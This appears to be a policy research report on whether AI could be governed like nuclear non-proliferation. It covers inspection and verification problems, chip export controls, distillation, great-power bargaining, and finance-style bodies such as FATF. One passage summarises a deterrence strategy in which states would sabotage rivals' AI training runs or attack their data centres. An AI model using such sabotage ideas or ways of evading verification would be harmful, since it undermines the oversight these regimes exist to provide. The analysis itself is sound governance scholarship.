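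Koopmanschap and Barten expect that search to be the first part of an agreement to fail. They think governments could supervise known sites and new chips even if the threshold fell, since they could always cut the power or stop production. But as fewer chips are needed, secret sites become harder to tell from ordinary buildings. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also lists the difficulty of proving a negative among the main challenges for AI agreements.

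Inspectors can be fooled even when they visit in person. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme included leaving non-working replica servers for inspectors to find after the real ones had gone. IAEA inspectors have to watch for dummy fuel assemblies for the same reason. Inspectors can check that equipment works, but this makes each visit slower and more expensive.

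The technical methods that a treaty would need most are the furthest from ready. Ansari reports an estimate that meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years for enough of them to come into use. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make factory monitoring harder. Ansari suggests aiming for chips that show signs of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, because no one can make tamper-proof chips.

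Relying on people would be cheaper. AI Frontiers, an online magazine, has published an argument that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies without waiting for futuristic technology. Auditors who could read internal messages and talk to engineers would probably notice a large secret project at those companies, but they would also see nearly everything a rival might want to steal.

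### Three inspections or seven

Governments had the same problem in 1963, when they failed to agree on a ban on underground nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site, and they might be spies. Early that year the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Each government based its figure on how much doubt it was willing to accept, not on a scientific calculation.

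In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, draws three warnings for AI from this episode. He considers a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs to each other and allow some monitoring. The agreement is meant to spare both sides a nasty surprise and doesn't limit what they may build.

Daley first warns that the evidence inspectors need is often mixed with secrets. To check the size of a run, they may ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can assemble compute and which sites do military work. Missile silos were easier to inspect because they were large, stayed in one place and had no commercial use. Biology is harder to inspect because a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. Daley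 places AI data centres between the two.

His second warning is that better technology may help less than engineers hope. An AI system that detects prohibited training from electricity readings might also work out a laboratory's research schedule from them. A government has to consider what its rival could learn from stored data using the tools available in ten years, and may therefore agree to share less.

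The third warning is that politicians decide how much verification is enough. In the test-ban debate, opponents correctly said that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Doing so would have been difficult, and supporters thought few governments would risk getting caught. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise cite any possible way of cheating as a reason to reject it.

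Daley mainly argues that these problems reinforce one another. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves more doubt. That doubt gives opponents at home a reason to demand stricter inspections, which increases the fear of spying. He recommends jointly designing monitoring that reveals only the fact in question, and testing how much else leaks out, before negotiators commit to numbers. Scientists spent two decades on similar preparations for the later complete test ban, a pace he considers far too slow for AI.

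Iran's dispute with the IAEA fits the first warning well, since Iran now treats information about its nuclear sites as help for anyone planning to bomb them. But such fear does not always prevent an agreement. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, although each could have used this information to choose targets. Panda thinks politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technical limits have, so better sensors would solve only part of the problem.

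### Is it the wrong model altogether?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn think governments should drop the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that the two differ in their range of uses, in how easily anyone can withhold them, and in how their value grows.

Nuclear technology has a few uses, and the bomb overshadows the rest. AI has uses in nearly every industry, so a system built around its dangers would interfere with much harmless activity. AI is "not a weapon at all", they write, and inspectors who treated it as one would look at the wrong thing. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, similarly calls it a category error to apply arms control's method of counting and capping weapons to a technology that supports a whole economy.

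Their most damaging point is about withholding. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works because its members control materials that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* similarly argues that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a real physical bottleneck, which AI lacks.

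Even an old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas a slightly better AI model brings only a slight advantage, so there is no obvious point in AI development at which to stop a country. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and on the regulators that already oversee medicines, loans and weapons.

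Supporters of control have reasonable replies. An agreement could leave most AI alone, and Baker and colleagues limit theirs to uses that involve thousands of chips for several months. Chips are also easier to withhold than Horowitz and Kahn suggest, at least for now. Ansari cites an assessment that American export controls have been "mostly successful" in slowing the spread of the best chips, despite the smuggling. The gradual value of AI also helps, because controls may still slow down everyone else if a few thousand chips go missing, whereas a single bomb that escapes control is a disaster.

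Horowitz and Kahn also wrote about nine months before Anthropic released Mythos. Governments have since seen a general-purpose model find and combine software flaws well enough to alarm finance ministries, so it is harder to say that AI's dangers come only from particular products built with it. Standards bodies can make banks and airlines use AI more carefully, but criminals will ignore their standards. Horowitz and Kahn are right that governments cannot lock AI away as they have tried to with plutonium. Their argument is weaker against a narrow agreement meant to delay a few capabilities, and they accept that export controls can buy time.

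### Chip export controls

The United States has already tried to stop the spread of advanced AI chips by restricting sales to China from October 2022 and extending the restrictions a year later. The controls resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group more than the NPT, because sellers decide what to withhold and buyers have promised nothing. They also change with American policy. In January 2026 the United States made it easier to sell China some powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200. Officials previously refused licences by default, but now consider each application separately if the exporter meets certain conditions, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

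For years, the rules let a Chinese company that could not import a chip rent one in a Malaysian data centre and use it over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, partly addressed this gap in guidance of 31 May 2026. BIS (2026) told exporters that they still needed licences to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated.

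A rule that took effect on 19 November goes further. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the chips might be diverted, but exempts many American-owned users there. BIS (2026) said in a press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The Treasury had also led the American response to Mythos, but the rule's stated purpose is national security, and the release does not mention financial stability.

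BIS may struggle to enforce all this. Avellar and Grunewald say its budget is relatively small and its technology outdated, and they doubt that the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would fully solve the problem. They suggest that exporters and independent auditors do much of the checking, and that governments could later use the same methods for an international agreement. If so, the export controls could serve as a trial of AI verification, although the inspected countries would have had no part in designing it.

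Even perfect enforcement would control only hardware. A company without enough chips to train a leading model can use distillation. It sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The result is usually worse than the original, but it takes much less compute, and the company never needs a copy of the weights. Under a limit on training runs, only the operations in the company's own run would count, not those used to train the stronger model. Nuclear power has no equivalent, because buying electricity from a neighbour's reactor doesn't bring a country closer to having plutonium.

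The owner of the stronger model can close accounts that seem to be collecting its answers to train another model, but those accounts may look much like any busy customer's. Nobody needs to collect answers from a model whose weights can be downloaded. Once a developer anywhere publishes the weights of a model that is good enough for a task, a chip embargo can limit how many copies someone runs but cannot take the ability away. Export controls are therefore better at slowing the development of new frontier models than at keeping existing capabilities from spreading.

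### Would any of this protect the financial system?

Controls could more plausibly reduce cyberattacks than the other dangers Lagarde described, but most of the proposals would not cover the attack itself. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave small-scale uses of AI outside their system, and concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale. A gang trying to break into a bank does not need thousands of chips for months. Limits on new training runs would also not remove hacking abilities from existing models.

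The controls could still delay the next generation of attackers. Suppose an agreement limited everyone outside a trusted group to a ninth of the compute a leading developer had used for a new model. If the compute needed to reach the same ability kept falling threefold a year, the outsiders would catch up in about two years. Distillation would shorten that delay, and theft or public release of the weights would end it. Securing the weights of the few models with the strongest hacking skills, and postponing their public release, would therefore protect banks better than a general count of chips.

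Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist, objects to non-proliferation as an answer to misuse but ends up close to this position. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers", the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it spreads more widely. Baker and colleagues, who want verification, also doubt that anyone could hold back a particular capability indefinitely, and expect that defences will eventually have to take over. Under both views, early access is essential for banks and software companies, so they can repair flaws during the delay.

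Controls would do little about the financial system's dependence on a few AI suppliers, and might increase it. If only licensed companies in two or three countries could offer frontier models, more banks would rely on the same ones, and European banks would have fewer alternatives if a government cut them off. An agreement could reduce the risk of a cutoff by guaranteeing continued access, similar to the NPT's promise of civilian nuclear technology. Downloadable models also offer some protection, because a bank can keep running its own copy even if the US government restricts access.

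The effect on share prices could be worse, because a strict cap on training would disappoint investors who expect larger models and growing demand. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, which they consider justified to avoid human extinction. A central bank would have to plan for those costs, because a sudden cap could set off the kind of market fall that Lagarde warned about in Venice.

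## Would rival powers agree, and does it need a treaty?

Inspectors can visit only countries that let them in, so an AI agreement depends first on whether rival governments want one. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the NPT together because each wanted fewer nuclear powers, and other countries joined partly because they got something in return. In 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but both rejected calls to slow the technology down. Financial regulators have spent fifty years getting countries to follow common rules without a treaty, and Lagarde has far more experience with their methods than with arms control.

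### What each side could offer

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a device before 1967. No single event defines the "haves" of AI, but two countries are far ahead. *Dall'accesso alla sovranità. Perché il dibattito globale sull'AI si sposta sulle infrastrutture* (Di Giulio, 2026) cites figures from a UN scientific panel that give the United States 75% of the computing power in the 500 leading AI supercomputers and China 15%. Companies from these two countries develop almost all the most advanced models. Because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few Chinese firms own the models, whereas governments owned the bombs, companies would have to carry out whatever Washington and Beijing agreed.

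Countries that have the AI models that are best at hacking might promise to guard the models' weights, delay publishing them, and let foreign experts test the models. Other countries would agree to go without such models of their own and to open their large data centres to inspectors. In return, they could get access to the models over the internet, early warning of software flaws, and computing time for their hospitals and universities.

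This bargain has a weakness that the nuclear one did not. In the 1960s West Germany, Japan and Sweden could all have built a bomb within years, so their promises not to were valuable. Most countries could not train a frontier model today, so the United States has little reason to reward them for promising not to.

Other countries' promise of restraint would matter more later. Lagarde put the cost of the largest training runs at nearly $1 billion. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, the same result would cost about $37 million after three years, even if chips got no cheaper. Dozens of governments and some criminal groups could afford that. But Washington and Beijing would have to start offering benefits now in exchange for restraint that would matter only later.

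The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea already have something to trade because they supply machines, processors and memory that the leading developers cannot easily replace. They would have much more bargaining power than, say, Portugal.

Access to AI is easier to supervise than nuclear aid. A country that receives a reactor also gets fuel and trained engineers, which might help a weapons programme. A bank that uses a model over the internet never receives the weights, and the developer can watch for misuse. But the supplier can end the service at any time, as Europe learned in June.

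Countries that buy nuclear fuel also worry about being cut off. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that cannot get fuel because of exceptional circumstances. An AI reserve could be a copy of a model, held in a guarded data centre in a neutral country, that approved banks could keep using if Washington cut them off. Unlike uranium, the model would be out of date within months unless its developer kept updating it. Every extra copy would also give thieves another target.

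### Europe between access and independence

The ESRB wants access to new frontier models, and Lagarde also wants Europe to build its own. An agreement modelled on the NPT might give Europe access on the condition that it joined as a "have-not" and stopped building them.

Europe would then find it hard to leave. If it stopped training large models for ten years, it would lose the engineers and experience it needed to start again. Nobody would take its threat to leave seriously, so it would have little protection if the United States broke the agreement. Japan, by contrast, has the industry and plutonium to build a bomb fairly quickly if it left the NPT, which gives its allies a strong reason to keep it satisfied.

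EU governments have avoided choosing between the American offer and their own plans. De Palo (2026), in *AI, l'Ue prepara il primo vertice dopo Pax Silica*, reports that the European Commission joined Pax Silica in June, soon after adopting a package of measures for "technological sovereignty". Pax Silica is an American-led group that coordinates investment, export controls and technical standards for AI, chips and critical minerals to depend less on China. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, presents it as an alternative to digital sovereignty, in which partners would use a trusted international network instead of each building everything at home.

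This is already a kind of bargain, in which allies align their policies with Washington's and expect better access to American technology. But it does nothing to bring China into an agreement, and membership does not guarantee that an American company can keep serving European banks. António Costa, who chairs the summits of EU leaders, planned to hold the leaders' first debate on AI as a security challenge before the end of the year.

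A rule about how frontier models are trained and released would serve Europe better than a rule about which countries may train them. For example, the agreement could let anyone train a frontier model if they secured the weights and let inspectors test it before release. Europe could then catch up without breaking the agreement. But if Europe did catch up, more parties would hold dangerous AI, which is what non-proliferation is supposed to prevent.

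### Deterrence between rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, recommends deterrence between the great powers and non-proliferation to keep dangerous AI from everyone else, including terrorists. It also recommends that the United States strengthen its own position, for instance by making more chips at home. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the AI data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

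Hendrycks and his co-authors call their form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to build superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals would first spy on the project and then secretly sabotage it, perhaps by corrupting a training run. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centres with cyberweapons and eventually bomb them. Because each government expects this, none makes the attempt. They think the great powers are already roughly in this position, since data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage.

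The non-proliferation part is closer to what Lagarde would need. Governments would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft, and require developers to build in safeguards against misuse. The United States and China could do this without much trust in each other, because terrorists with a biological weapon or criminals who could disable a payment system would threaten both.

Deterrence is the more doubtful part. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate for a nuclear attack, which would have been obvious. Under the new strategy, a government would have to strike before the dangerous event, based on research it believed a rival was doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues that states would struggle to see how close a rival was to superintelligence. A government that overestimated its rival's progress might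 start a war over an ordinary model, and one that underestimated it would act too late.

The strikes on Iran wrecked enrichment plants, but inspectors then lost track of the uranium. Bombing a data centre would likewise destroy chips, but not copies of the model weights stored elsewhere or the engineers' knowledge. It might also cause the crisis Lagarde wants to prevent, because the same data centres and power lines may serve banks.

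### Is restraint harder than it was with bombs?

Critics of the nuclear comparison say AI is too profitable for governments to hold back. Nobody made money by selling hydrogen bombs, whereas a model that finds software flaws is a product, and a country that restricts it may lose sales, tax revenue and influence. This is a good argument against a broad limit on AI but a weaker one against a narrow limit, since Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public while restricting Mythos 5 to selected organisations.

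Private ownership seems a smaller obstacle. Private companies run nuclear power stations in many countries, under licence and with inspectors on site. In June the American government got two AI models switched off in less than a day. Companies may even want governments to bind them all at once. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that on 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to advance their models more slowly, and that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run two of Anthropic's main competitors, said they agreed. A company that slows down alone loses customers to the others, but an enforced rule would remove that disadvantage.

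The uncertainty about AI's dangers is the hardest objection to answer. Everyone who negotiated the NPT knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had shown them how a nuclear war might begin. No AI system has caused a disaster on that scale. Governments may honestly disagree about whether one could, and each can easily adopt the estimate that suits its own industry. Mythos narrowed the disagreement about hacking, because officials could see what it did, but it did not resolve the disagreement about superintelligence.

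Supporters of an agreement reply that the NPT never required its signatories to be friends. Moscow signed largely because it feared a West German bomb, and Washington dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet that had stood in the treaty's way. Rivals still act on that kind of self-interest. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, with their trade dispute unresolved, both sides said that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

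The shared interest is less complete in AI. Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their best models, which wins them users abroad. Washington would most want to restrict these releases, while Beijing would most want an end to American chip controls. The obvious trade is for China to limit the releases in return for easier access to American chips. But the United States tightened its controls in November, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. If he is right, access to American chips is becoming less valuable to China. But he also thought that China was probably many years behind in chips, in which case the best ones would still be worth a lot to it.

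### What governments said in 2026

European leaders asked for global rules but said little about limits. At the G7 summit in June, Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, proposed global standards to protect work, privacy and human sovereignty, according to Euronews' *Dibattito sui limiti dell'AI* (2026). Such standards could govern how employers and public bodies use AI, but would not stop a dangerous model from spreading.

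In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The General Assembly had created this forum in August 2025, together with the panel of 40 scientists whose figures Di Giulio cites. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a global mechanism and said that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust", according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). He also wanted AI to reach the billions of people who still lack it, and many participants talked about closing the gap between rich and poor countries. These participants think AI has spread too little, so they would be hard to persuade to support non-proliferation.

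China took up this theme. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that countries had a right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides (Xinhua (2026), in *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue*). Two weeks later, China submitted a position paper to a UN meeting on cybersecurity. A Chinese state newspaper presented it as a call for equal "AI sovereignty" and quoted an expert who accused the United States of using AI as a weapon against other countries (Tao and Sun (2026), in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*). Letting Washington decide who gets the strongest models would be the opposite of what China proposed.

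Neither Beijing nor Washington welcomed the September calls to slow down. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, answered Amodei by saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Trump said there was a "conspiracy" against AI, according to LaPresse's *AI, l'Onu avverte* (2026). The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, published a letter on the same day as Guo's remarks, warning governments and developers that AI failures could paralyse essential services and destabilise critical infrastructure.

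Nine days later Xi arrived in Washington. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the talks, but the leaders ended them without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out. On 26 September both governments confirmed they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed on a dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists competition over technology among the issues left unresolved.

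An incident channel could help protect the financial system even though it would not limit anyone's AI. If criminals used a Chinese model to attack American banks, Beijing could quickly tell Washington that it was not behind the attack and help trace the criminals. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, a few weeks before they agreed on the partial test ban and five years before they signed the NPT.

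Describing the dialogue in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

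Trump went further on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. He told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow it, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Turkey's state news agency reported the word as "globalist" instead of "robust" (Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026)). "Globalist" would mean he was objecting to international rules in particular rather than strict rules of any kind, but either version would rule out what Lagarde reportedly proposed. At the same summit, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according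 to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Trump and Xi did agree in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military AI decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He later described the agreement more narrowly, as covering only a "major military operation". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government had explained by the end of the month how the agreement would work. The agreement extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders would find it very hard to verify either promise, and neither would prevent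 hacking.

The Trump administration is less hostile to AI controls than Trump's speech suggests, and accepts limits that it can impose and lift by itself. It took two models off the market in June, and days before the speech it restricted Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. China accepts common rules in principle, but wants the UN to make them and wants them to widen access. An AI version of the NPT would require the US to share control and China to accept continued limits on access to some technology, and neither moved closer to doing so in 2026.

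### How finance gets compliance without a treaty

Bank regulators faced a similar problem when money began to cross borders more freely. A country that made its banks safer also made them less competitive. In 1974 the failure of Herstatt, a German bank, left banks in other countries without payments they were owed, and central bank governors from the main economies set up what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Its standards have no legal force, but they work because members write them into their own laws.

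The committee's 1988 agreement required banks to hold capital, mainly their shareholders' money, of at least 8% of their assets, adjusted for risk. The United States and Britain had agreed on a common approach the year before and had made it clear that foreign banks in their markets might have to meet it. Because the two countries controlled the main markets, this in effect made the rule hard for others to refuse. Japanese banks held less capital but needed access to London and New York, so Japan began to negotiate seriously.

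Since 2012, teams of supervisors have compared each member's rules with the Basel standards and published a grade. In 2014 they judged the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. This embarrassed the EU but brought no penalty. Basel needs the support of its large members to work well, and it moves slowly without it. The committee completed its latest major set of capital rules in 2017, and by the start of 2026 the United States had still not put them into force.

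A Basel-style committee for AI could set minimum standards for protecting weights, testing models before release and reporting incidents. Members could adopt them without a treaty and revise them as the technology changed. But the Basel Committee brought together supervisors who already had power over their banks, and the United States has no comparable regulator for AI companies. The committee would also struggle to agree on a numerical standard, because regulators can measure capital at least roughly but have no accepted measure of how dangerous a model is.

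The Financial Stability Board (FSB) covers a wider area but has even less formal power. The G20 governments created it in 2009, after the financial crisis, to spot dangers that no single national regulator covers. Its members agree to undergo peer reviews and to let the IMF and World Bank assess their financial systems. Each year the FSB publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital.

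Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed an AI version of the Financial Stability Board in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023). Their "Geotechnology Stability Board" would watch for AI dangers and coordinate the response of national authorities. Such a board could name the AI suppliers on which too many banks depend, and regulators could then demand backup arrangements. This would address Lagarde's worry about concentration better than any non-proliferation rule. But the board would have no inspectors and no control over exports, so it could not keep a model from an attacker.

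The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) comes closest to non-proliferation. The G7 founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed themselves to its standards. Since 2012 these have included freezing the assets of people and companies that the UN Security Council has linked to the spread of nuclear weapons. FATF puts pressure on a country in stages:

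1. Experts from other countries examine its laws and check whether the authorities enforce them.
2. If they find serious gaps that the country does not close in time, FATF puts it on a public "grey list" with a plan for improvement.
3. Countries with the worst failings go on a "black list", and FATF asks its members to treat business with them as high-risk or to restrict it.
4. Banks abroad, which fear fines from their own regulators, ask customers in a listed country more questions, charge them more or drop them.

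Most of the effect comes from the last step, which no international body has to carry out. In the IMF paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that capital flowing into a country fell by an average of 7.6% of its GDP after FATF put it on the grey list. Governments often change their laws to get off the list.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed a system based partly on this model. A new international organisation would certify countries that supervised AI developers properly, rather than certifying the companies themselves. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Even a government with no interest in AI safety would have to regulate its AI developers if it wanted its industry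 to trade with certified countries.

Exclusion works poorly against great powers. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but had not put it on either list by the end of 2025, and no group could exclude American or Chinese AI without badly hurting its own members. Exclusion also gives no leverage over countries that have already lost access, the "toxic states" Lagarde blamed for financing attackers. North Korea has been on the black list for years, and its hackers still steal from banks and cryptocurrency companies.

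Even so, this route would suit Europe much better than an AI version of the NPT. Europe has little to bargain with in an agreement based on who holds frontier models, but it could bargain with access to its market. By Lagarde's figures it has a fifth of the world's AI customers, and its existing law already applies to many foreign developers. European regulators could refuse to let banks use a model unless its developer met common security standards and promised notice before cutting off access. The developer might be unable to keep that promise if the US government ordered otherwise, but it would have a commercial reason to object.

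Finance's methods could therefore spread good practice among countries that want to trade, but the most dangerous capabilities would still require an understanding between the United States and China. That understanding need not begin as a treaty either. If American and Chinese officials agreed on tests of models' hacking ability, regulators elsewhere could require developers to run them before selling a model, as Japan and others followed the American and British lead on bank capital. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods could be a start, and his department already has a seat on the FSB. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but neither is known to have proposed common tests.

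## How did observers respond, and did Lagarde repeat the idea?

No named economist, arms-control specialist, official or AI researcher appears to have responded directly to Lagarde's proposal. Coverage of it in English, Italian and Spanish consists of news reports and rewrites of them. The governments that argued about limits on AI later in 2026 were responding to each other or to Anthropic's chief executive.

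Observers had little to respond to, because only a paraphrase of Lagarde's comparison became public, without any terms that an expert could test. They also had other AI news to follow on 17 June. The G7 leaders were discussing the technology in Évian, and Anthropic's two models had been offline since Saturday. The lack of response is therefore weak evidence of what specialists thought of the idea.

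### One speech, several stories

The Next Web reported Lagarde's call for a nuclear-style regime for AI, while Il Sole 24 Ore reported her worries about Europe's dependence, share prices and financial crises. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. Its entry on the speech, OECD's *ECB President Warns of AI-Induced Financial Stability Risks* (2026), is closer to Il Sole 24 Ore's account. It lists systemic risk, market weaknesses and dependence on a few technology companies, and classes the speech as a "hazard" because no harm had yet occurred. It doesn't mention non-proliferation, possibly because an AI system wrote the summary.

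Some reporters covering the heads of state wrote little or nothing about Lagarde. Bastianello (2026), in *Mattarella all'Ue*, reported from Venice for the Italian news agency AGI without mentioning her. The Diplomat in Spain named her only as a guest speaker.

*Lagarde Urges Nuclear-Style AI Treaty After 109-Bank ECB Test*, published by Yellow, a site that covers cryptocurrency, also reports the nuclear comparison. It makes the same main points as The Next Web's article and seems to be a rewrite of it, so it is not independent confirmation. Its headline changes "governance" to "treaty", and it calls the comparison "rare" where The Next Web called it "unprecedented". It adds as background that the IMF had pointed out the lack of any global cybersecurity authority to coordinate a response to attacks.

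Two weeks later, The Next Web changed its description, reporting in *AI’s hopes and fears take over the world’s big central-bank gathering* (2026) that Lagarde had called for governance modelled on "Cold War arms control". That phrase fits the superpowers' deals with each other better than the NPT. Press coverage had thus added a treaty to the proposal and changed its historical model without any known new statement from Lagarde.

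### How new was the comparison?

The Next Web called the comparison "deliberate and unprecedented from a sitting ECB president". The ECB has had only four presidents since it opened in 1998, and the first three had left by 2019, before AI was a major concern for central banks. The claim therefore mostly means that Lagarde had not made the comparison in her own earlier speeches.

Lagarde's Bratislava speech of November 2025 was about adopting AI and integrating capital markets. Her Bologna lecture of March 2026 came closer to the June proposal. Decode39's *From risk to uncertainty* summarises the lecture as arguing that geopolitical fragmentation and AI could pull the world economy in opposite directions and so make international cooperation more necessary. Lagarde had already recommended a minimum of cooperation with rivals on AI safety, so only the nuclear model could have been new in June.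 The Next Web may be right that no ECB president had used that model before, but it gives no evidence that anyone checked.

Two of its other claims are weaker. It called the speech the sharpest framing yet from a central bank chief, which is true only if the IMF is excluded, because Georgieva's warning a week earlier was at least as blunt. It also said Lagarde went further than any previous statement had by treating financial instability, rather than the technology itself, as the main risk. But the Bank of England had already warned in April about the growing debt behind AI investment.

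Researchers outside central banking had been proposing and criticising nuclear models for AI for several years. That debate continued after Venice, but it was mostly about war and had little to do with banks. In July, Asagiri (2026), in *From the Nuclear Age to the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote about an assembly of Nobel laureates, AI experts and religious leaders who were to discuss AI, nuclear weapons and war together at Castel Gandolfo, the papal residence near Rome. Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia and winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, told the gathering that technology should serve humanity as a whole (Santos, in *AI must be developed and governed in the interests of humanity*), but neither he nor Asagiri was responding to a proposal about financial stability.

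Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs institute, published a paper that is more relevant to Lagarde's idea, though it isn't a reply to her either. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) casts doubt on whether governments could rebuild the treaties of the superpower era, since there are now three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes in several regions. According to the paper, nuclear powers are investing in deterrence instead. France, for example, announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal.

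Perry World House sees more hope in AI. Concern about the technology has already led to some modest cooperation that reduces nuclear risks outside the usual arms-control talks, and the institute is starting a project to find further measures that Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept. It hopes that talks about AI can help nuclear diplomacy, which is in poor condition to serve as the model for AI that Lagarde reportedly wanted.

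### What the other speakers in Venice wanted

The three heads of state who followed Lagarde all wanted Europe to have more AI of its own, and none asked for anything like arms control.

President Mattarella came closest to discussing treaties. He said a few private companies were entering areas, starting with space, that had belonged to states and to organisations set up by international treaties. He quoted an Italian jurist's maxim from eight hundred years ago, that everyone is king in his own house, and added that this did not extend to other people's houses or to shared spaces. He was complaining about who makes the rules, and did not suggest keeping any particular capability from spreading.

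Mattarella said that 99% of the world's population were passive users of the new technologies, because only a few people could understand how they worked or take part in programming them. He wanted this reversed urgently. That conflicts in one respect with a non-proliferation regime, which would deliberately leave some of that knowledge with the few. He also asked EU governments to drop their "timidity" and carry out strategies they had already discussed at length.

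King Felipe agreed with Lagarde that nobody could stop the change, but he thought people could rein it in. He recalled that the printing press had critics too, and that many of their complaints survive because they were printed. In his full speech, published by Casa Real, the Spanish royal household, he asked Europe to respect its laws and freedoms without arriving late, since latecomers depend on others' decisions.

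President Seguro described a race between a market-driven American model of AI and a Chinese one directed towards state control. He said Europe had a different path, based on rights and democracy. According to *Portugal* (2026), a report by the Portuguese news agency Lusa, he argued that Portugal, Spain and Italy need not accept a "peripheral role", but often lacked scale and coordination. He focused on how Europe could compete, and the report contains no proposal for an agreement with Washington or Beijing.

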